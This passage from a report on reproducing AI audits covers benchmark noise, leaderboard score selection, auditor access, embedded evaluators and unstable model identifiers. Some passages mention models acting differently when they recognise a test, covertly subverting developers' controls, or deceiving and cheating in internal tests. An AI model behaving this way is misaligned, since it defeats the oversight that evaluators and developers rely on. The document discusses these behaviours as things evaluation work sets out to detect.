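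The best remedy is to test several formats and report the range of results. Sclar and colleagues' tool, FormatSpread, does this without needing the model's weights. It searched 320 formats on GPT-3.5, a hosted model, for less than $10 per task on average. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that rerunning the same template does not test whether a finding holds when the format changes. A refusal rate that holds in only one format is little evidence of how the system treats its users.

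### Choosing which scores to publish

Developers who can choose their own test conditions can also improve their ranking without improving their model. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examines a leaderboard for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Contributors may specify their own prompts, and giving one model its best prompt while the others kept their defaults changed the rankings. A developer could do this in good faith by reporting whichever prompt worked best during development.

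An independent organisation can avoid this problem by running every model itself. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) tested the major models this way, using the same prompts for all of them except Claude. It published every prompt and answer. It also compared its scores with the developers' own, which a reader of a developer's report could not have done.

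Even when testing is independent, developers can be selective if they decide which results become public. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, shows visitors answers from two unnamed models and asks which they prefer. It turns the votes into scores similar to chess ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there shortly before it released Llama 4. Companies did not have to publish every variant's score, so they could publish only the best.

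Some of the winner's lead would then be luck. To measure this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model without telling Arena. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

Arena correctly replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, but a developer who publishes only the better score benefits from this noise. The margins were about 21 points either way. If they are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. Arena estimates the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to disappear as new votes come in. The two sides disagree mainly about how large the effect is and how long it lasts. Neither is neutral, since several of the paper's authors work for Cohere,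 which has models on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product.

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to ban the withdrawal of scores and to limit private variants. Arena's policy as of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants privately and withdraw them, but Arena now marks such a model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public release. This addresses the role of luck in the published score, but outsiders still cannot see how many variants a developer discarded. Arena also now keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that it had quietly stopped showing 205 of 243 models while officially listing only 47 as retired.

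### Gains on thirty questions

Small benchmarks make lucky results more likely. AIME 2024, a mathematics competition that became a popular test of reasoning, has 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) ran nine small open-weight models 20 times each on this and two other mathematics tests. The standard deviation between runs with different seeds was 5 to 15 points, and especially high on the two smallest tests.

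Scores could also change with the computer cluster or test harness used. One model's score on AIME 2024 varied by up to 8 points between clusters. A second model scored 22.2% with one test harness and 17.7% with another, while a third scored 26.6% with both.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-tested published models under the same conditions, with ten runs for each of the smaller benchmarks. Several teams had used reinforcement learning to improve DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model. One team had reported gains of 10 to 15 points for its Open-RS models, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. On AIME 2024, the original model averaged 28.7% and Open-RS1 averaged 28.9%. Only the DeepScaleR variant was clearly better than the original across benchmarks.

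Some gains held up in the re-run. Training on worked solutions from stronger models still improved results, and reinforcement learning helped some models that had not already learned from a stronger one. Hochlehnert and colleagues released their code in a container and recommend at least ten runs on small benchmarks, which outsiders can also do with a hosted model.

### Agent tests that depend on live websites

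Tests of AI agents also depend on an environment that can change. Suppose an agent must find the cheapest flight from Oslo to Rome on 12 March. A month later, the price is different, and after 12 March the task is impossible. The airline may also redesign its booking page or start blocking automated visitors. Any of these changes can lower the agent's score even if the agent is the same. The score can also rise, for instance if someone posts the answer online.

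Test designers can keep the environment fixed by supplying their own copies of the websites. WebArena, a 2023 test of web-browsing agents, includes a working shop and forum that testers run on their own machines and can reset. This lets another team start from the same state, but the copy becomes less like the real web over time. Tests that use live websites have to be repaired as the sites change. In 2025, the maintainers of OSWorld, a test of how well agents use a computer, released a corrected version partly because websites had changed. Repairs keep the tasks usable, but scores from before and after a repair are not directly comparable.

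The tools an agent uses can also change between runs. If a weather service changes the format of its replies, the harness may count correct tool calls as failures. Testers can record the replies and play them back, but a different agent, or the same agent on another run, may make a request that nobody recorded. A simulated service can answer new requests, but testers then have to show that it behaves like the real one.

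### Hidden test sets

Once benchmark questions are public, they can end up in a model's training data and inflate its score. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* gives signs of such contamination as one reason for replacing the benchmarks on its leaderboard. Readers can rarely detect contamination from a paper, and developers may not know everything in their training data.

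New test questions can expose overfitting. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that some models that had improved on AIME 2024 showed little of that gain on AIME 2025. They interpret this as a sign that the models had adapted to the older test instead of getting better at mathematics in general.

Hidden test sets are meant to prevent the problem. In many machine learning competitions, an independent organiser keeps the test data secret until the end. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend this arrangement where possible, because it also stops researchers from accidentally leaking test data into training. But outsiders cannot check the questions or the marking. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks when private evaluators conceal part or all of a test, which leaves readers to trust the evaluator as well as the developer.

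To test a hosted model, the tester has to send the questions to the provider's machines, where the provider can store them. Singh and colleagues note that developers who serve their own models to Arena receive every prompt visitors send them. In an experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as judge, so the gain may not carry over to its live leaderboard. But a private audit set is also a fixed list of questions. After its first use on a hosted model, it remains secret only if the provider does not keep the questions or train on them.

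## Getting access and permission to test

The provider of a hosted model decides how much of it an outside auditor can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) contrasts black-box access with white-box access to the model's weights and internal calculations. It also describes "outside-the-box" access to the company's records, such as training data, documentation and earlier test results. At the time, audits of leading AI systems relied mainly on black-box access.

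### Levels of access

| Access | What it can settle | Can a second team get the same access? |
|---|---|---|
| Public app or API | Whether the system gives a certain kind of answer, and how often | Yes, while the provider keeps that version in service |
| API with logprobs | How close the model came to a different answer | Only where the provider offers them |
| Model without filters | Whether the model or a filter stops a harmful answer | Only if the provider agrees |
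| Fine-tuning | Whether the model lacks an ability or merely hides it | Sometimes, but it must repeat the training |
| Weights | How the model works inside, and how it stands up to stronger attacks | Yes for open-weight models, almost never for others |
| Internal records | What the company tested, when, and what it found | Only if the company shows it the same records |
| A place inside the company | How the company trains, monitors and uses unreleased models | Only if the company admits it |

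Black-box access is enough to prove that a failure exists. If a chatbot gives a tester working instructions for making a nerve agent, nobody needs the weights to show it. Finding no failures through black-box testing is much weaker evidence that none exist, because the auditor can try only some of the possible prompts. Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor with the weights can search more efficiently by calculating how each small change to the input would alter the output. Such a search may find an attack that works on a model that has withstood thousands of hand-written ones.

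A black-box auditor also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, the refusal may come from the model's training or from a filter that the provider could loosen at any time. Testing the model without its filters would show which, but outsiders can rarely repeat such a test. Abraham and Bucknall note that for some dangerous-capability tests of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported the highest score across several internal snapshots, including variants without safeguards. Customers can't access those variants, so outsiders can't reproduce the scores without Anthropic's help.

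Fine-tuning means training a model further on a small set of examples. If a model that always failed to write malware can write it well after a little fine-tuning, it probably had most of the skill already. To check the result, a second team usually has to repeat the fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned copy stays in the first team's account.

Evaluators could keep their questions secret from the provider by running the model on their own computers, but *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that companies almost never hand over the weights of a proprietary model. It describes a compromise from August 2026, in which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google could not see, and the institute could not see Google's assets. Both sides still had to trust some parts of the set-up that Google controlled.

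Some questions cannot be answered by testing a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. Serious harm could occur while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Apollo, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, argues that testing only the final version could not have caught a recent security breach involving an OpenAI agent and Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to place its own staff inside AI companies, but that does not affect its argument about timing.

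Records alone may not be enough either. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents is as stuck as one with none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people.

Deeper access lets auditors answer more questions, but fewer teams can get it, so fewer can check the answers. It can also mean testing a system less like the one the public uses. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that the models tended to respond more cautiously to users who appeared to work at AI labs. Evaluators working from a company's office would therefore benefit from repeating key tests from an ordinary account.

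### Terms of service and account bans

Even an auditor who only needs the public interface must accept the provider's terms of service. Abraham and Bucknall read the terms of nine providers and found that six restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. Only Cohere's terms name benchmarking explicitly. The terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict using the service to build competing products, in language broad enough that a company could apply it to benchmarking. Together AI, which hosts other developers' open-weight models, also prohibits benchmarking, but an auditor can avoid that restriction by running the weights on other hardware.

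The survey counted six clauses but did not measure how many audits they have stopped. In its one example of enforcement, Anthropic cut off API access for a competitor, OpenAI, in July 2025, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. That case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university team. But a team planning a year of repeated tests has to accept that the provider could invoke the clause at any point, most likely after an unflattering result.

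Account bans are a more immediate risk, because safety testing looks like abuse. To measure how often a model helps with phishing, a tester has to ask it for phishing emails many times, which usage policies forbid. If the provider's monitoring suspends the account after 300 of 1,000 prompts, the result is incomplete. A second team might be suspended at a different point, or not at all, so the two results would cover different prompts.

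*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies make two commitments. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue researchers who test a company's models in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts for such testing. Because a company could favour friendly researchers, the paper suggests that an outside body, such as a university, decide who qualifies, or that the company at least justify suspensions and allow appeals. Hundreds of researchers signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

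Companies have adopted parts of this. OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its existing promise for security researchers to academic research on model safety, though the scope remained unclear. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to report software flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt. These promises are still voluntary. Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to create a safe harbour instead. They suggest that testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider. The ban on commercial purposes would exclude many of the people who audit AI systems, including specialist firms and perhaps journalists. If testers had to notify the provider before a test, the provider could treat their accounts differently from those of ordinary users.

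### Evaluators inside the companies

In 2026, the debate about access shifted to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside an AI company. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and proposed such evaluators as a way to verify that it had. They would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and could publish their findings. According to Krywko, Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged employee-level access (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

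Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set five conditions:

- Evaluators keep editorial control. No AI company owns them, does other significant business with them or makes their pay depend on what they find.
- Each company admits several organisations with different expertise, which may report where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
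- Evaluators publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access. The company may redact only through a process with a time limit, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
- The company cannot retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators' funding does not depend on pleasing it.
- Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, except to data belonging to customers and other third parties, and can speak to staff one-to-one.

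If a company met these conditions, another team could check much of an evaluator's work. Evaluators from a second organisation could examine the same evidence inside the company, and outsiders could examine whatever the company had not redacted.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the private talks. The companies feared that reports would expose trade secrets and that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. They discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. Such a ban would protect secrets but also stop an evaluator from running the same examination at two companies in the same period.

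*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that until at least 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over publication, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic replied that its established evaluators choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that firms new to its models need its approval for their reports at first. OpenAI denied seeking a veto over entire reports. According to the company, it normally cuts confidential details, and evaluators are free to disclose that a cut was substantial.

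The companies also have a security argument. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information about the company's safety work could help malicious actors, and that other details, such as those about computing power and training, are commercially sensitive.

The signatories of the open letter did not deny this, since their own conditions allow redactions for security and intellectual property. The dispute is over how much should count as either. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what a lab considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. The details of a training method, for example, might help a competitor and also explain why a model learned to deceive. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical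 one". Chiodo thought that a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has already failed on safety. Both also worried that evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff would find it hard to criticise them.

#### What the evaluators got

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six people working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require redactions.

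Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR says that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

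This is better than a report with undisclosed cuts, because readers know what they are missing. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to interpret it. A second team would be most useful here because it might weigh the same evidence differently, but readers who can't see the evidence can only decide whether they trust METR.

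OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four partners: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited written reasoning. They can also review selected internal tests of whether models deceive, manipulate or cheat. Transluce states that this access is not comparable to an employee's.

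OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, decides on requests for more access, and may ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. It accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. The unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce will publicly list the access requests that OpenAI refused.

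The restriction on internal-only models means that Transluce's public findings will all concern released models. This removes much of the public benefit of inside access, because outsiders can already test released models to some degree, and Apollo expects some of the gravest risks to arise in internal ones. However, other teams will have some chance of checking Transluce's public findings from outside.

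Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six evaluators work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice if it did. Under the publication terms quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that and explain how it limits the conclusions. If Chiodo is right that auditors mainly need to talk to people, the restriction on information from employees applies to the auditors' most valuable source.

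NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agreed that it fell short, but welcomed the choice of partners and hoped the pilots would lead to fuller access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up with broader access in early 2027, but have not yet settled the terms.

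Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or refute them. A second team could also test a specific claim, such as "models have not attempted subversion during internal use", more easily than a general verdict that a company is careful.

### Legal rights of access

All of this access depends on the companies' consent. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, would not get to test new models from the two companies. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Laws could give auditors more secure access, but current laws do so only in part.

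| Route | Who gets access | To what | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Researchers whom a national regulator has vetted | Data held by very large platforms and search engines | In force, with detailed rules since October 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The European Commission and experts it appoints | General-purpose models, through an API or the source code | In force since August 2026 |
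| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Independent evaluators whom the company selects | The most capable released version and the one with the fewest safeguards | Voluntary, published July 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody | Nothing, but large developers must disclose what part outside evaluators played | In force since January 2026 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Auditors or evaluators who partner with the companies | Whatever they agree | Voluntary pledge, 2026 |

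Article 40 gives independent academics the strongest right of access. Researchers apply to a national regulator and must show that they are independent of commercial interests and will study systemic risks in the EU. If the regulator approves, the platform must hand over the data, although it can ask for changes to protect security or trade secrets. The researchers must publish their results free of charge. A second team could apply for the same data, so this is the only route in the table that would let one academic group check another's work without the company's invitation.

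The data access rule in the EU's Digital Services Act was written for social media and applies only to services that the European Commission has designated as very large, which means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It could cover the chatbot Grok's replies on X, or AI answers in Google Search, since the Commission has designated both services. It gives researchers data about what a system did, such as records of past answers, but no right to run new tests on the model.

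The code of practice, which explains how developers of the most capable models can comply with the AI Act, comes closer to what a model auditor needs. Signatories promise independent evaluators free access to the released model, to its written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to train on the evaluators' prompts without permission, which would help keep a private test set usable. Finally, they promise not to retaliate against evaluators for testing or publishing if the evaluators meet conditions such as following the company's disclosure policy. This protection is close to the safe harbour Longpre and colleagues asked for.

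Under the code, companies choose the evaluators using criteria they publish themselves, so a researcher they reject has no claim to access. Companies may also skip outside evaluation if a model is similarly safe to one they have already assessed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. The Commission can order access even to a non-signatory's model under Article 92, but other auditors benefit only if the Commission appoints them.

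In the United States, outside testing exists mostly as pledges and proposals. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and require tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* summarises a federal law proposed by Anthropic that would give developers above a certain threshold six months to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them.

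A duty to hire an auditor may achieve little if the law defines the audit badly. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A company that can choose its auditor can look for a lenient one. Anthropic's proposal addresses this with a system for rating and assigning evaluators. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, goes further by proposing a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each job. The federation compares this to financial auditing, where auditors accredited by an independent board must check company accounts.

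If a neutral body assigned auditors, an auditor's findings would have less effect on its next contract. It would also be easier to send a second auditor to repeat a disputed test, because the first auditor's client could not prevent it by declining to pay. But paying the fees would be voluntary, so companies with the most to hide could stay out, and auditors would still need access that only the company can give. Accreditation also takes time, and good auditors are scarce. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, and that nobody can audit a role the team lacks.

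## Establishing which system is being tested

An auditor reaches a hosted model only through a name, such as "gpt-4o" or "deepseek-chat". The provider can change the system behind that name, so a second team using the same name may test a different one.

### What makes an identifier stable

Ristea and Mavroudis call an identifier stable over a context if every observation in that context leads to the same configuration. In symbols, let $r(i; c)$ be the configuration that identifier $i$ leads to in observation $c$. Then $i$ is stable over the context $C$ if there is a single configuration $s$ such that

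$$r(i; c) = s \quad \text{for every } c \in C$$

An identifier may refer to the same system only within a certain period, country or group of users, or some combination of these. For example, a model name might refer to the same system for one customer over a week but not over a year, or to different systems for customers in two countries on the same day. An audit finding needs an identifier that keeps referring to the same system for as long, and for as many people, as anyone relies on the finding. Without one, nobody can tell which system the auditor tested, even if the finding is correct.

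Software developers and publishers have solved this problem in several ways. Git, a system for tracking changes to code, identifies each saved version (a commit) by a hash of its content. Different content gives a different hash, so a commit hash cannot come to refer to other code. A package version such as "1.4.2" is a label that a registry ties to a particular file, so it works only as long as the registry keeps the file. In 2016, the removal of a small package called left-pad from the npm registry broke thousands of builds that depended on it. A DOI sends readers through a central registry to the document's current address, and it depends on the parties involved keeping their commitment to maintain it.

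A dated snapshot such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" resembles a package version, except that the user of a hosted model has no downloaded file whose hash they can record and check later. A snapshot is still better than an alias such as "gpt-4o". *LLM Code Smells* (2026) classes the use of an alias as a programming fault and recommends replacing it with a dated name such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" and recording that name. This is good advice, although it relies on the provider's claim that snapshots do not change.

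### OpenAI's system fingerprints

Each answer from OpenAI's older Chat Completions API includes a short code called system_fingerprint, a more detailed identifier than the model name. According to documentation quoted in the OpenAI forum post *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, the code represents "the backend configuration that the model runs with". The user who wrote the post sent gpt-3.5-turbo four requests and got two different codes.

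Ristea and Mavroudis tested the codes on a much larger scale. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they collected 69,600 fingerprints, 11,600 for each of six model names. They sent identical requests in rounds of 100, always with the same prompt, temperature 0, a fixed seed and the same account, so any variation came from OpenAI's side.

| Model name | Share of the most common fingerprint | Distinct fingerprints |
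|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 (alias) | 7.2% | 223 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4o (alias) | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |

Even the most stable snapshot had 37 fingerprints in two months, so an auditor who recorded one fingerprint could not expect a second team to get the same one.

The fingerprints were better at showing which snapshot an alias pointed to. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 fingerprint values with the August 2024 snapshot, 94% of that snapshot's total, and none with the other two gpt-4o snapshots. This fits OpenAI's documentation, which stated that the alias pointed to the August version.

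A new fingerprint indicates a new configuration, but the answers may stay the same. OpenAI does not publish what goes into its fingerprints, but vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, does. By default, vLLM's fingerprint combines the software version, the way the operator has split the model across chips, and a hash that covers details such as the model's identity and numerical precision. If an operator spreads the same model over eight chips instead of four, the fingerprint changes, though users would probably notice no difference. An unchanged fingerprint does not guarantee an unchanged configuration, because vLLM also lets operators replace the fingerprint with any fixed text.

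Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that none of the six names was stable enough to serve as a reference, but their data don't fully support this. They define an unstable identifier as one that leads to *materially* different configurations, yet they counted fingerprints without comparing the answers. Some of the 223 configurations behind gpt-4.1 may have behaved identically. The test does show that system_fingerprint cannot identify a system, and that the provider can change the serving stack behind a dated name.

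*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead defines stability by behaviour. The distribution of answers to a fixed set of prompts must stay the same, so a model with 223 fingerprints could still count as stable.

Outsiders are losing even this imperfect signal. OpenAI has deprecated the field and left it out of its newer Responses API, which OpenAI's *Create chat completion* recommends for new projects.

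### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall surveyed nine companies that serve their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and seven hosts, including Amazon Bedrock, Together AI and Replicate. They settled on 29 questions, plus four for hosts, before scoring, and answered them using public documents and ordinary API access. When every company scored zero on a question, they searched for counterexamples.

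One person did all the scoring, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score. The co-author did not score the companies independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would have agreed. The survey also measures only what outsiders can see, so a company that scores badly may still keep excellent records internally.

| What outsiders can find | Providers |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 of 9 |
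| Documentation of a name that stays fixed to one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A central list of which snapshot each alias leads to | 2 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names a snapshot customers can call | 1 of 9 |
| A way to match an API response to the evaluation that describes it | 0 of 9 |

Most of these companies publish a lot about safety, but almost none specify which version the results describe. Anthropic is a partial exception. Since Claude 4.6, its undated model names have referred to fixed snapshots, and the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released version. However, some of the card's dangerous-capability scores came from other internal snapshots.

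The last row is zero because no provider offered a public way, such as an attestation, to check which model ran. The model name in an API response is the provider's own statement, so an auditor could not confirm that the named snapshot ran even if a card listed the right one for every score. None of the nine providers tied its content policy to particular model versions either, so an auditor cannot tell which rules applied to the version in a safety report.

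### The GPT-5 system card

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), one of the most detailed safety reports in the survey, gives results for models labeled gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking. Developers cannot use either name in OpenAI's API, which instead lists the alias gpt-5 and the snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card does not link its labels to any dated snapshot.

Readers can partly match the card's model names to API models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) explains that GPT-5 in the API is the reasoning model from ChatGPT, and that the non-reasoning model is available as gpt-5-chat-latest. The card came out on 7 August 2025, the date in the name of the API snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07, so a reasonable guess is that gpt-5-thinking refers to that snapshot. The only candidate for gpt-5-main is gpt-5-chat-latest, which is an alias.

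The guess would still be wrong for some of the results. SecureBio, an outside organisation that tested the model's knowledge of biology, used a version of gpt-5-thinking dated 13 July and a variant without the usual refusals dated 26 July. OpenAI checked a "near-final version" for signs of deception. Some of the testers who tried to get the model to help with biological weapons worked partly with earlier versions.

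OpenAI also ran its tests for severe risks with verbosity, the setting that controls the length of answers, higher than customers can select in the API, and it warns that this can change scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, the 74.9% in its launch announcement came from the API's default verbosity, while the card's result came from the higher setting. An outside team with the right snapshot could repeat the launch test but not the card's.

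Similarly, the card's figures for older models come from the latest versions of those models, so they may differ slightly from the figures OpenAI published at launch.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) still uses this style of labelling, calling the model "gpt-5.4-thinking". OpenAI could remove much of the ambiguity by putting a snapshot name and the settings above each table of results.

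### Eleven models called deepseek-chat

The GPT-5 card has test results without a callable name. With deepseek-chat, the name stayed callable while the model behind it changed. DeepSeek's *Change Log* records eleven releases under that name:

| Date | Model behind deepseek-chat |
|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 |
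| 26 December 2024 | V3 |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 |
| 24 April 2026 | V4-Flash |

Some of these changes were large. By DeepSeek's own figures, the March 2025 update raised the model's score on the AIME mathematics test from 39.6 to 59.4. Two teams that tested "deepseek-chat" a month apart could have reported those two scores and both been right. The September 2025 updates came a week apart, so a test that took two weeks could have mixed answers from two or even three models.

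DeepSeek tied each of these updates to a named version and a date, so they were not silent. An auditor who recorded the time of every request can usually work out which model answered. The change log is less reliable for requests sent close to an update. On 12 August, Willison (2026) wrote in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* that the new model was available, with no obvious announcement from DeepSeek, but its entry in the change log is dated 13 August.

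Including a version number in the name did not prevent the model behind it from changing. In April 2026, DeepSeek announced that it would discontinue deepseek-chat in July and told developers to use names such as deepseek-v4-flash. That name first pointed to a preview. It switched to a version with new post-training on 31 July, then to a different model, V4.1 Flash, on 10 September. The newer name deepseek-flash switched to an updated version of V4.1 Flash on 17 October.

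*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) shows how to report model aliases. The researchers requested two aliases, deepseek-chat and deepseek-reasoner, and recorded what the API returned. Every successful request returned the name deepseek-v4-flash and the same fingerprint, so they reported the aliases as two settings of one model instead of two models. They added that the matching names and fingerprints did not prove that the weights were identical.

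### Chatbots, APIs and other hosts

Results from testing a model through the API may not apply to the chatbot of the same name. GPT-5 in ChatGPT launched as several models with a router that chose between them for each request. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals such as when users switched models, so its choices could change without a new release. Once users reached their limit, ChatGPT switched them to smaller "mini" models. An auditor who pasted several hundred prompts into ChatGPT could have tested three or four models.

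Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the seven providers with both a chatbot and an API disclosed which snapshot the chatbot was using. Only Mistral included chatbot updates in its change log for developers.

DeepSeek's update of 31 July 2026 changed the model in the API but not the one in its app or on its website. The app also combines the model with web search, file reading and a safety check. DeepSeek did not make these available to developers until November, and then as optional settings. A test of refusals through the API with the safety check off could therefore understate how often the app refuses.

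Third-party hosts introduce further differences. Groq automatically sends requests for some older Llama models to newer ones. Cohere withdrew command-r-03-2024 from its own API on 15 September 2025, but Amazon Bedrock served it until 19 August 2026. During those eleven months, a team that wanted to repeat a test from Cohere's API had to use Bedrock and assume that the model behaved the same way there. Only one of the seven hosts, Together AI, disclosed the numerical precision of individual models.

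Such differences can show up in very short answers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compared single-token answers from many models at temperature 0. Within one host, the answer was the same every time in 90.4% of cases. Pooling hosts of the same model lowered the share to 84.5%, because some hosts consistently gave a different answer from the others.

A host may occasionally run a different model from the one it advertises. *Forty Questions* (2026) used one-word answers to check for this and found 92 matches and four mismatches. One mismatch, for Kimi K2.5, was probably the right model with its reasoning switched off. Another, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, appeared to be a different lab's model. Most hosts in this sample seem to have served what they claimed, but a report that names only the model omits the host, which can affect the result.

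### Content-hashed versions

Replicate, one of the seven hosts, had the strongest identifiers in the survey. It identifies each deployment by a hash of its content and keeps older versions available under their hashes. A second team can therefore request the exact version the first team tested, which was never possible with deepseek-chat.

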